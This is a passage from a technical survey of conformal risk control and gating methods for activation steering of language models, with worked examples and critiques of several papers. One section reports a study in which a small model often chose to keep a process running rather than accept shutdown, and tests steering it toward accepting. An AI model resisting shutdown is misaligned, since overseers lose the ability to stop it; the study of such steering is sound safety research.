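If an overseer edits only when the prediction set contains just "successful", the failure rate of its edits depends on those sets alone, whereas coverage is averaged over all sets. With 1,000 inputs and 90% coverage, 100 sets can miss the true outcome. Suppose 200 sets contain only "successful", and the other 800 are larger and always contain the true outcome. All 100 misses would then be among the 200, and half of the applied edits would fail. This is the worst case, but misses do tend to be concentrated in small sets,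 because a set with two of the three labels is more likely to include the true outcome than a set with one.

The two quantities are easy to confuse. Ashok and May state the coverage guarantee as if it applied to each single prediction their system makes. They train probes on the prompt's activations to forecast what a model will do, such as which answer it will give after writing out its reasoning. If the probe is confident enough, the system returns the forecast and skips the written reasoning. Their confidence cut-off is the lowest one at which at least 90% of the confident forecasts on a validation set are right, which is different from the conformal threshold.

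This rule targets the right quantity and worked well in practice. Across 27 text classification datasets, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%. The probes could also predict whether the model would refuse or abstain. They gave high-confidence predictions on 15% to 83% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and over 90% of these were correct. But their accuracy at predicting whether the model would follow a required JSON format was only 84% on one dataset. Some shortfall is expected because picking the lowest cut-off that looks good enough favours cut-offs that did well on the validation set by chance. The probes also failed to predict whether an answer would be wrong, so they couldn't serve as need detectors for wrong answers.

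Two established methods control the error rate among selected cases. For each candidate cut-off, Learn-then-Test tests the hypothesis that more than 10% of the edits above it fail, and uses the cut-off only if the data reject that hypothesis. For example, suppose 10 of the 200 edited calibration cases above a cut-off failed. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be 10 or fewer failures only 0.8% of the time. At 90% confidence, the limit for a single cut-off is 10%, so this one would pass. With 20 candidates, a simple correction for multiple tests lowers the limit to 0.5%, and a cut-off could have at most 9 failures in 200 cases.

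The other method works on a batch of inputs. For each input, it computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the edit will fail. The p-value is 1 plus the number of failed calibration edits with a predicted chance of success at least as high as this input's, all divided by 1 plus the total number of failed calibration edits. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once, then picks which inputs to edit so that the expected share of failures among them is at most α. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of the m inputs' p-values is at most kα/m, and selects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. With 99 failed calibration edits, no p-value can be below 0.01, so in a batch of 1,000 inputs at α = 0.1 the procedure edits at least 100 inputs or none. This method could suit offline processing of many prompts, but not a system that has to decide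 on each prompt as it arrives.

### Conformal risk control

Sometimes the thing to limit isn't a missed label but a cost, such as right answers that the edit breaks. Conformal risk control handles any loss between 0 and 1, as long as the loss moves in one direction as some setting θ changes. If raising θ can only reduce the loss, the rule is to choose the smallest θ for which

(sum of calibration losses at θ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

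The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The added 1 treats the new case as if it had the worst possible loss. The chosen θ is therefore at least as cautious as the one the same limit would give if the new case's loss were known, and a more cautious θ can't have a higher loss. Split conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 if the set misses the true outcome and 0 otherwise. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the rule allows nine misses, which puts the threshold at the 90th score again.

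A gate that decides whether to apply an edit fits this framework well. Let θ be the predicted chance of success that the gate requires, and let the loss be 1 if the system applies the edit and breaks a right answer, and 0 otherwise. Raising θ means fewer edits, so the loss cannot increase. With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.02, the system can choose the lowest θ at which the edit breaks no more than 19 answers. *Taming Variability* (2025) builds its loss for language models in the same way, multiplying a flag for bad outcomes by a gate that only gets stricter. The method needs the true outcomes only during calibration.

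The resulting limit is on broken answers per input, not per edit. If the system edits 10% of inputs and breaks 2% of all answers, a fifth of its edits do harm.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to limit unnecessary interventions. The method changes which tokens the model may pick but does not change its activations. After each candidate token, a classifier on the model's hidden states estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe. If the estimate is below a threshold c, the system rejects the token and tries others, up to 40 in total.

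If the classifier were perfect, a formula would bound the chance of intervening on a response that would have been safe anyway. For prompts that all have a probability p of a safe response, the bound is

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

which is 11% for c = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Real classifiers make errors, so the researchers calibrate c instead. They collect safe responses from the unmodified model and record the lowest estimate that each one reaches. An intervention would have occurred if this minimum is below c, so the loss only rises with c, and they choose the largest c that keeps it within the limit. In their tests, the rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed α.

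The safety gains came with weak guarantees. In one comparison, the share of harmless responses rose from 76–86% to about 93% on three datasets, but with α between 0.45 and 0.85. At 0.85, the guarantee allows the system to interfere with up to 85% of the responses that were already safe. The same Llama model labelled the classifier's training data and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect quirks in how that model labels responses.

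The guarantee would carry over to steering almost unchanged, because it depends only on when the gate first triggers during an unedited response, not on what the system does next. Someone could calibrate a gate for an activation edit on questions that the unedited model answers correctly, without running the edit. An edit can't break an answer it never touches, so the share of right answers broken would also be at most α on average. But the guarantee bounds only the harm, so an edit that never fixes anything would also satisfy it.

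### When the loss can fall and rise

Steering strength doesn't fit the standard rule. As the strength increases, failures to steer become less common and then more common, so neither a stronger nor a weaker edit is always the cautious choice. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly for non-monotonic losses like this one.

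The main danger comes from testing many intervention strengths and selecting one that passes. For example, a system might test 20 strengths, each with a true failure rate of 15%, and accept any that fails in at most 9 of 99 calibration cases. Each strength has a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the 20 results were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one passed, and the system would then use a strength that fails 15% of the time under a stated limit of 10%. The real risk is smaller because neighbouring strengths give similar outcomes, but selection still makes the failure rate look lower than it is.

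Angelopoulos replaces the one-direction requirement with stability. Compare the setting chosen from the n calibration cases with the setting that one would choose if the new case were included as well. Let β be the most by which the first choice can have a higher expected loss than the second. If the second choice keeps the expected loss at or below α − β, the expected loss on the new case is at most α. For a loss that moves in one direction, β is zero and the original guarantee follows. For other losses, the paper derives bounds under different conditions:

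| Loss | Main conditions | Possible excess over α |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss from 0 to 1 | Independent cases, a fixed grid of settings, and one setting with no loss on any input | About 7 points with 1,000 cases and 21 settings |
| Smooth loss | Each case's loss changes at a limited rate L, and the average loss crosses α with a slope of at least m | L/(m(n + 1)) |
| Errors among selected cases | The cut-off moves few places when someone removes one case | 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K/(n + 1) |

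The first row isn't much help with failure to steer, because no strength works on every input. It can apply to harm, since a strength of zero causes none. But an excess of 7 points raises a 10% limit to 17%.

The second row is more promising. Suppose that one unit of strength can change any prompt's loss by at most 2, and that the average loss falls by 0.5 per unit where it crosses α. With 1,000 cases, the excess is 2/(0.5 × 1,001), or 0.4 percentage points. A curve that falls and then rises can qualify if it clearly passes below α before rising. But a success-or-failure label jumps from one value to the other, so the loss would have to be smoother, such as each prompt's failure rate over many sampled responses. More basically, the curve may never get down to α. In the invented example of the inverted U, the best strength still fails 52% of the time, so no method of choosing a strength can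 reduce failures to 10%, and the system would also need a gate.

The third row gives such a gate a guarantee on its precision. The loss is α when the system leaves an input alone, 0 when it edits and succeeds, and 1 when it edits and fails. Suppose α = 0.1 and the system edits 200 of 1,000 inputs and fails on 20 of those. The average loss is (20 × 1 + 180 × 0 + 800 × 0.1)/1,000 = 0.1. In general, the average loss is at most α exactly when the failure rate among edited inputs is at most α. Raising the cut-off can increase or decrease the average loss, because an input that is no longer edited goes from a loss of 1 to 0.1 if its edit had failed, and from 0 to 0.1 if it had succeeded.

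K in the table is the expected value of the largest shift in the cut-off, counted in places in the ranking, that removing one case can cause. It is small if the predictor ranks well. If the failure rate stays around α over a wide range of cut-offs, as it might with a predictor that can't tell prompts apart, removing one case could move the cut-off many places.

With K = 3, 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, the formula gives an excess of about 0.5 points in the loss averaged over all inputs. The excess failure rate among edited inputs is this figure divided by the share of inputs that the system edits, so a system that edits a fifth of inputs could exceed its limit by 2.7 points. Angelopoulos states the bound without this division, which matters more the fewer inputs a system edits.

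Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data, and acknowledges that nobody has proved this estimate valid for this purpose. In an image classification test with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with the uncorrected rule and slightly above with the corrected one. Ashok and May's cut-off is essentially the uncorrected rule, so it was probably close to valid wherever their probes ranked inputs well.

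Prinster and colleagues prove a second result for losses that can rise or fall as the setting becomes more aggressive. Their method starts at a setting known to be safe and moves towards more aggressive ones. It stops before the average loss (with an allowance for the new case) first exceeds α, even if the loss falls below α again further along. The guarantee again has an excess term, which depends on how smoothly the loss changes and how far the chosen setting moves when one calibration case replaces another. They tested the method on medical answers, where it removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. It kept this share within every target they tried and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

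For steering, this method has the same limitation as the first row of the table. The search can start safely at a strength of zero if the loss is harm, but it can't begin if the loss is failure to steer, because a strength of zero then fails on nearly every input.

### Guarantees near steering

Nobody appears to have published a conformal guarantee on the outcome of an activation edit. Hedström and colleagues do calibrate when and how strongly to steer, and they prove a bound for their own method. Two other papers use conformal ideas alongside activation edits, but apply them to something other than the edit's outcome.

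In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) label each step an agent takes as a success or a failure. The agent is a Llama-2-7B model that carries out science experiments or household tasks in a text-based simulation. They estimate a reward for each step by sampling ways the task could continue, and compare it with the rewards of known successful steps and known failed steps. If 4 of 99 failed steps have a reward at least as high as the new step's, the p-value for failure is (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. They label a step a success if only its p-value for failure is below 0.1, and a failure if only its p-value for success is. Each kind of mislabelling then has a probability of at most 10%.

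The researchers used the labels to train probes and to build a steering vector, which they added once, at the third step. Steering raised accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% for generating several attempts and picking the best. They describe the steering results as preliminary. The 10% limit applies only to the labels, not to the probes, and it would still hold if steering had made the agent worse.

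*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) has a gate that scores how atypical a prompt's activation is and ranks that score against those of held-out reference prompts. The gate weakens the edit as the prompt becomes less typical, and switches it off when the prompt's score exceeds every reference score. By the same rank argument as before, a prompt exchangeable with 99 reference prompts would score above all of them only 1% of the time. So the gate will rarely switch off steering on ordinary prompts, but this has no bearing on whether steering them works.

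The closest match to the original question comes from robotics. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) steer a robot by rewriting its instructions while it works. For example, "put the bowls away" might become a series of more specific commands. Rewriting helps in some situations and hurts in others, so they train a benefit predictor to forecast how much it will raise the success rate. The system rewrites only when the predicted gain is above a cut-off, which they set so that only 10% of the calibration cases where rewriting did harm exceed it. If new cases resemble the calibration cases, the system will rewrite instructions in at most about 10% of the cases where rewriting would do harm.

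The table compares this with steering whenever the predicted gain is at least zero. The last column follows from the rates that they report:

| Setting and cut-off | Helpful cases steered | Harmful cases steered | Harmful share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, zero | 70% | 39% | 30% |
| Simulation, conformal | 68% | 9% | 10% |
| Real robot, zero | 100% | 61% | 17% |
| Real robot, conformal | 99.6% | 2% | 1% |

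This is a large reduction in harmful steering for almost no loss of helpful steering, but the effect on overall performance was much smaller, presumably because many of the harmful cases were only slightly harmful. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 70.9% of attempts when the system always steered, 75.0% with a cut-off of zero, and 76.0% with the conformal cut-off.

Predicting harm on the real robot may also have been easier than it looks. The reported rates imply that rewriting was harmful in a quarter of the cases, as would happen if it hurt on exactly one of the four tasks. The predictor might then have only needed to recognise that task, much as a steering predictor can do well by recognising the concept.

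The guarantee limits the share of harmful cases that the system steers, so precision still depends on how common harmful cases are. In the simulation, about 44% of cases were harmful, and the harmful share of steered cases also happened to be close to 10%. If 90% of cases were harmful and the rates in the second row stayed the same, 55% of steered cases would be harmful.

The method is not specific to robots or instructions. To use it for an activation edit, a researcher could measure gains as in the calibration test proposed earlier, train a predictor of them, and set the cut-off using held-out prompts on which the edit lowered the success rate. By the rank argument, α = 0.1 requires at least nine such prompts, and a few hundred would give a much steadier cut-off. If the edit seldom does harm, finding a few hundred could take more computation than training the predictor.

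## How do existing methods decide which inputs to edit?

Few published methods for deciding when to edit a model's activations predict whether the edit will help. Most estimate whether an edit is needed by measuring something about the unedited model, such as how likely it is to be wrong, and apply the edit when the measurement crosses a threshold. MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), which Hedström and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, also tests once per task whether the edit helps, but for each input it measures only whether an edit is needed.

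### The smallest edit that lowers the predicted error

MERA starts with a linear probe for each layer. The probe predicts the model's error on a question, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h:

predicted error = w · h

If the predicted error is at or below a threshold α, MERA leaves the activation alone. Otherwise it looks for the shortest vector v that brings the predicted error down to α. Adding v changes the prediction by w · v. Any part of v that is perpendicular to w makes the edit longer without changing the prediction, so the shortest edit lies along w and has the form c × w. The predicted error after this edit is w · h + c‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. Setting this equal to α and solving for c gives:

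v = ((α − w · h) / ‖w‖²) × w if w · h > α, and v = 0 otherwise

Suppose w = (0.1, 0.2), h = (3, 2) and α = 0.4. The predicted error is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is above α. The squared length of w is 0.05, so c = (0.4 − 0.7)/0.05 = −6 and v = (−0.6, −1.2). The edited activation is (2.4, 0.8), and its predicted error is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.4, which equals α. This edit has a length of about 1.3. Changing only the first number would take an edit of length 3 to reach the same prediction.

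(The paper also has a one-line formula for c that takes the larger of the fraction and zero. The fraction is negative whenever an activation needs an edit, so this formula would give zero in exactly those cases. It should take the smaller of the two.)

One number thus determines both whether to edit and how strongly. With α = 0.4, an activation with a predicted error of 0.7 gets an edit three times as large as one with a predicted error of 0.5. MERA applies the rule separately at every token and layer, so it can edit some tokens of a response and skip others.

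The formula guarantees only that the error predicted by the probe falls. The model's actual error may not fall, because a direction that predicts error does not necessarily control it. MERA therefore also tests the edit on questions with known answers.

### The test on a whole task

Hedström and colleagues set aside 210 or 250 calibration questions per task and try ten values of α between 0 and 1. For each value they measure how much the edit changes the model's accuracy. They discard every value whose gain doesn't exceed a margin b, and use the remaining value with the largest gain. If none remains, MERA edits nothing on that task. The margin is

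b = √(log(2K/δ) / (2N))

where K is the number of thresholds, N is the number of calibration questions and δ is the accepted chance of a false conclusion.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If N independent measurements all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by more than b is at most 2e^(−2Nb²). Setting this probability to δ/K and solving for b gives the formula. Dividing δ by K keeps the total probability of such an error across all K thresholds to at most δ. With 10 thresholds, δ = 0.01 and 300 questions, the measured gain must exceed 11.3 percentage points. With the 250 and 210 questions that the researchers used, it must exceed 12.3 and 13.5 points respectively.

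These margins are too small to support the intended guarantee. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that each measurement lies between 0 and 1, which is true of accuracy. But MERA tests the change in accuracy, which on a single question can be −1 (the edit made a correct answer wrong), 0 or 1. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the width of the range, so it should be twice as large, or 22.5 points with 300 questions and nearly 25 with 250.

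Few edits would pass such a test, and Hoeffding's inequality makes it stricter than necessary. Suppose an edit fixes 30 of 250 answers and breaks 5, a gain of 10 points. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, 35 changed answers would include 5 or fewer breaks only about once in 90,000 tries. This is strong evidence of a gain, even after allowing for ten thresholds, yet the edit fails under both versions of the margin. The Learn-then-Test method from the previous section could use this more sensitive test. The researchers instead suggest choosing α on one part of the calibration data and testing only that value on the rest. With 250 questions split evenly, this would raise the printed margin to 14.6 points, because halving the data widens the margin more than testing ten thresholds does.

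Even with a correct margin, the guarantee covers only average accuracy on one task. An edit that fixes 40% of all answers and breaks 10% would pass. The guarantee doesn't identify which answers the edit will break or limit how many. It also depends on later questions coming from the same source as the calibration questions.

### MERA's results

The tests used the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The five tasks were spam detection, financial sentiment, yes-or-no questions about financial headlines, and high-school and professional exam questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark. Each answer was read both from the logits at the end of the prompt and from the first valid answer in the generated text, which gives 12 results per task.

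The score for an improvement is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible. Going from 60% to 70% accuracy scores 0.25, because the edit gained 10 of the 40 missing points. A loss is divided by the original accuracy, so going from 60% to 45% scores −0.25.

| Task | Gains | Exactly zero | Losses | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Spam | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.87 |
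| Sentiment | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.70 |
| MMLU, high school | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.33 |
| MMLU, professional | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |

More than half of the 60 results are exactly zero, presumably because no threshold passed and MERA made no edit. Both losses are 0.01, or about one question in 210. An ordinary difference-of-means vector lowered accuracy in 25 of the 60 cases. When MERA controlled the same kind of vector, there were 15 gains, 45 zeros and no losses. The gate may not account for all of this large reduction in harm, because MERA also changed the strength and edited every layer instead of one.

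MERA's gains look less impressive next to a baseline that always gives the most common answer. On the yes-or-no task, with answers read from the end of the prompt, the six models started at 33% to 64% accuracy and finished at 66% to 70%, while always answering "no" would score 67.5%. On the spam task, the three models that improved in this mode finished at 88% to 89%, while always giving the more common label would score about 86%. The edits may therefore have done little more than push the models towards the more common answer, which requires no information about the individual question. Hedström and colleagues don't compare MERA with this baseline. It can't explain at least one result, since the instruction-tuned Qwen went from 7% to about 72% on sentiment, where the most common label is right 55% of the time.

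The reported numbers also don't fully fit the stated rule. The instruction-tuned Gemma had 90% accuracy on sentiment and could gain at most 10 points, so no threshold should have met the 12.3-point margin, yet the paper reports a gain. The main results also score two cases as zero, while a separate list of raw accuracy changes shows losses of 2 and 4 points for them. These may be reporting errors, but they make it hard to know how strictly the researchers applied the test.

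### Gates that recognise a topic or a behaviour

CAST, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer on each input. As Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe it, CAST compares the hidden state with a direction that represents a condition, such as "this request is harmful", and steers if the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. A search over layers and thresholds picks the ones that best separate two sets of example prompts.

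A threshold chosen this way may not transfer to other kinds of prompts. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) ran CAST's search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which selected layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25, then tested the gate on datasets not used in the search. The gate correctly fired on harmful requests, but also on many ordinary maths questions. Another gate, Latent Guard, which compares a prompt with typical harmful and harmless ones, missed many harmful prompts.

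Kwon and colleagues propose averaging the similarity to a refusal direction over all layers and steering when the average is positive. This separated the maths questions from the harmful requests more consistently. They built the direction from only harmful prompts, subtracting the activations on those the model answered from the activations on those it refused. The method may therefore be most likely to steer when the model was going to refuse anyway. That suits their goal of making refusals more helpful, but the method would be poor at finding harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

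*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli et al., 2026) uses a similar gate to make models decline unanswerable questions. It steers with sparse-autoencoder features linked to declining, and the gate applies more of the edit when those features are already more active. It applies 88% of the edit at the average activity for declined questions and 12% at the average for answered questions. On a benchmark of questions about images, LLaVA-1.6 correctly declined 50.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 33.2%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. The researchers chose the gated version on validation data but don't report results for the same configuration without the gate.

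Two other methods adjust the strength of the edit instead of switching it on and off. AdaSteer, as Kwon and colleagues describe it, uses two directions, one for harmfulness and one for rejection, to set the strength. DSAS (Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering), the Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues method described earlier, scales the edit at each token by a probe's estimated probability that the token is toxic. All these gates respond to what the text is about or how the model is behaving, and none is trained on whether the edit worked.

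### Gates that detect drift

*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes MAGS, which monitors a few attention heads as the model writes. Using the prompt alone to decide whether to edit would be too early, because a chain of reasoning can be sound for many steps before it goes wrong.

MAGS first samples correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. For each head and problem, it subtracts the average output on correct solutions from the average on incorrect ones. It then finds the few directions that account for most of these differences. During generation, MAGS measures how the head's output deviates from its average on correct solutions and takes the part of that deviation that lies along these directions. The drift score is the squared length of this part. If the score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores on correct solutions, MAGS removes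 this part from the output.

Suppose the correct average is (1, 1), the only error direction is (1, 0) and the head's output is (4, 3). The deviation is (3, 2), so the drift score is 3² = 9. If this exceeds the threshold, MAGS at full strength changes the output to (1, 3), which removes the drift and leaves the second number unchanged. MAGS also edits some correct steps, because some always exceed a percentile threshold. At the 95th percentile, a correct solution of 300 tokens would trigger about 15 edits per head.

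| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Gemma-4-E4B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 47.8% → 53.0% | 61.4% → 64.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.0% → 86.7% | 89.9% → 91.3% |
| HumanEval (code) | 56.1% → 60.4% | 56.0% → 60.4% |
| MBPP (code) | 56.2% → 57.4% | 58.7% → 60.4% |

Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, but most of the gains are small. The gain on HumanEval is seven problems out of 164. Even for the largest gain, on MATH-500 with Llama, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (42.8% to 51.6% before, 48.6% to 57.4% after). The accuracy of 53.0% after the intervention is also the best result among the settings the researchers tried on the same benchmark, and the settings with a weaker correction reached only 49.2% to 50.2%.

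The researchers credit the threshold with protecting correct steps. But the steering methods they compare with MAGS differ from it in the correction as well as the threshold. Those methods push activations in a fixed direction, while MAGS removes a component that depends on the current activation. The researchers don't test MAGS without the threshold, so their results don't show whether the threshold or the new correction produced the gains.

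### Trying the edit and checking the result

A system can also find out whether an edit works by running it. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tested such a policy in September 2026. The model reads a scenario about a shutdown and chooses between two answers, STOP, which accepts the shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. The goal is to change KEEP to STOP without affecting unrelated tasks. The policy works as follows:

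1. A classifier estimates from the activations whether the scenario is about a shutdown. If the probability is below 0.45, leave the model alone.
2. If the model already prefers STOP, leave it alone.
3. Otherwise try five strengths from weakest to strongest, from 1% to 20% of the activation's length. The steering direction comes from the gradient of the difference between the KEEP and STOP logits.
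4. Accept the first strength that changes the preferred answer to STOP, as long as the two valid answers keep at least half of the total probability and lose no more than 0.02 of it. If no strength passes, keep the unedited output.

The classifier detected 72 of 96 new shutdown scenarios. Each of the 72 appeared twice, with the answers in both orders, and the model preferred KEEP in 84 of these 144 cases. The policy changed 2 of the 84, and had earlier changed 2 of 39 on the validation set. In all four cases, the model already chose STOP when the answers came in the other order, so the edit may only have changed choices that were already close.

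The edit changed none of the 192 decisions on unrelated tasks, but it could have affected only 16 of them, because the classifier wrongly flagged 8 of the 96 unrelated scenarios. If the edit changed those 16 decisions as rarely as it changed KEEP answers, we would expect about 0.4 changes, so finding none is limited evidence that the edit is safe.

This is the only one of these gates that measures whether the edit helps on each input. It can do so because the desired answer, STOP, is known in advance, but then a system could also output STOP directly. Without a known answer, a check can confirm that the output changed or remained fluent, but not that it improved. Measuring improvement in free text would require a judge, as in Fan and colleagues' search for a working strength. Davaripour also points out that five attempts give any edit more chances to succeed, and that a fair test would give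 a comparison method the same number. A random direction tried at the same five strengths might also have flipped a few close choices.

### The same edit with and without a gate

To find out whether a gate helps, researchers have to run the same edit with and without it, and choose the best strength for each version. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did this for three kinds of edit: a difference-of-means vector, a probe direction (ITI), and LinEAS, which learns a map from toxic to non-toxic activations. For each version, they chose the strength that gave the least toxic text within a fixed budget. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which measures how poorly the model predicts text, could rise by at most 5%, and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3%. The table gives the toxicity of the responses without and with the DSAS gate:

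| Edit | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Difference of means | 13.7% → 8.6% | 4.5% → 3.5% | 14.2% → 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% → 11.8% | 7.0% → 3.2% | 18.8% → 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% → 4.0% | 6.5% → 2.3% | 15.6% → 12.8% |

The gate reduced toxicity in all nine comparisons by allowing a stronger edit. At the same nominal strength, a gated edit is weaker than an ungated one and removes slightly less toxicity. But the gate stays mostly closed on encyclopedia text and exam questions, so the edit can be strengthened within the same limit on side effects. Training the gate on uninformative labels produced the same results as ordinary steering, so the benefit depends on what the gate detects.

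They also report results for CAST (11.5%, 14.1% and 11.1% toxicity on the three models) and MERA (13.2%, 4.6% and 15.3%). These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the gate because the methods use different edits. They do show that a gate doesn't guarantee lower toxicity, since CAST left Gemma's responses about three times as toxic as the ungated difference-of-means vector did.

In a second comparison, *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) combined the CAST and DSAS gates with a difference-of-means vector in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3-1.7B and varied the steering strength. At the same toxicity, both gates gave lower perplexity than steering every token. On Qwen, however, the gates made little difference to MMLU scores.

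Their own method adds gates for the individual numbers in an activation. A fixed gate keeps only the numbers that clearly differ between desired and undesired examples. With 700 examples of each kind, a number must separate them with an AUROC above about 0.61 or below 0.39. A second gate depends on the current activation. It models each number's values on desired and undesired text as two bell curves, and edits the number only if its current value is more likely under the undesired one. If the curves have means of 0 and 2 and equal spread, for example, the gate edits a value of 1.5 but not a value of 0.4. Here are the results of adding these gates to CAST, again within a fixed budget for lost capability. Concept removal means steering the model away from a subject such as football, and its score is a percentage of the unedited level:

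| Gates | Toxicity, Gemma | Toxicity, Qwen | Concept remaining, Gemma | Concept remaining, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CAST alone | 3.7% | 3.6% | 65% | 67% |
| CAST and fixed gate | 2.8% | 3.2% | 70% | 62% |
| CAST and activation-dependent gate | 3.1% | 2.2% | 46% | 62% |
| CAST and both | 2.1% | 2.1% | 49% | 61% |

With DSAS in place of CAST, adding both gates cut Gemma's toxicity from 3.5% to 0.5%. Only part of this drop is evidence for choosing when to edit, because the fixed gate removes the same numbers from the vector on every input, which amounts to using a better vector. The activation-dependent gate does respond to the input, and it improved on CAST alone in all four columns. But not every gate of this kind helps, and one that edits a number whenever its value is typical of undesired text raised Gemma's toxicity from 3.7% to 4.5%.

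The DSAS and GAPS comparisons are good evidence that a need detector reduces the side effects of steering, and they agree with Liu's finding that a gate prevented much of the damage to correct answers. But the comparisons measure toxicity on prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and capability on encyclopedia sentences and exam questions. A gate can do well by telling these kinds of text apart, without distinguishing toxic prompts on which the edit works from those on which it backfires. No published comparison of activation edits appears to test a gate on that distinction.

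## When should an overseer leave an input alone or pass it on?

The gates in the previous section only determine whether to edit. An overseer can often also pass the input to a person or to a safer fallback, such as a fixed refusal. The best action depends on how likely each one is to end badly and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The theory starts with classifiers that can withhold a prediction.

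### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for declining. As Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state it in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and declining costs c, which is less than 0.5. If the most likely class has probability p, choosing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore decline when

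1 − p ≥ c

With c = 0.2, the overseer decides only when p is above 80%. An error in its estimate of p matters only if the estimate falls on the wrong side of that threshold. For example, estimating 88% when p is 96% leads to the same decision.

Passing a case on is the closest an overseer comes to declining, and its cost is roughly fixed. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which concerns content moderation, sets this cost at the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay. The consequences of leaving the activations unedited vary, because the user then gets whatever the model produces.

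When nobody can set a penalty for declining, an overseer can instead fix an acceptable error rate and decline as rarely as that limit allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses this approach. Conformal risk control similarly uses a limit on harm instead of a penalty for each mistake.

### Choosing between three actions

Suppose that a bad output costs 10, spoiling a good one costs 4, and a review costs 1. The edit fixes 60% of bad outputs and spoils 5% of good ones, and the reviewer always catches and corrects a bad output. If q is the chance that the unedited output is bad, the expected costs are:

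leave = 10q

edit = 10q × 0.4 + 4 × (1 − q) × 0.05 = 0.2 + 3.8q

review = 1

The table adds a column for an edit that fixes only 20% of bad outputs:

| Chance of a bad output | Leave | Edit (fixes 60%) | Edit (fixes 20%) | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 1.34 | 2.54 | 1 |

With the better edit, leaving the output alone has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a bad output is below 3.2%, editing does from there to 21%, and review does above that. At 5%, the edit spoils more outputs (4.75% of the total) than it fixes (3%), but it is still worthwhile because a spoiled output counts less than half as much as a bad one. If each counted as a loss of 10, editing would only be worthwhile above 7.7%.

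Suppose the overseer believes the edit fixes 60% of bad outputs when it really fixes 20%. At a 5% chance of a bad output, the overseer edits, and the true expected loss is 0.59, which is worse than doing nothing. The mistake does more harm at a 20% chance, where the overseer edits with a true expected loss of 1.76, compared with 1 for a review. Overconfidence about an edit therefore does the most harm when it keeps risky cases away from a reviewer. With the true fix rate, editing is the best action only when the chance of a bad output is between 9.1% and 10.3%, so having the edit available adds almost nothing.

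An error in q is often less serious than an error in the fix rate. A forecast of 15% when the truth is 5% leads to the same action, because both lie in the range where editing is best. An error in the fix rate moves the ends of that range for every input.

### Ranking inputs by the benefit of switching

The example gives every input the same fix rate, but an overseer with a forecast for each input can do better. Suppose input A has a 30% chance of a bad output and the edit would fix 95% of those, while input B has a 15% chance and the edit would fix none. Editing A gives an expected loss of 0.29, which is too low to justify a review. Leaving B alone gives an expected loss of 1.5, so the overseer should send B to the reviewer, even though A is twice as likely to produce a bad output without an edit.

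Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*. They look for a policy that keeps as many of an existing policy's decisions as possible while holding the rate of bad outcomes within a set limit. The best such policy changes the decision on the inputs where doing so lowers the risk most, which are not necessarily the inputs with the highest risk.

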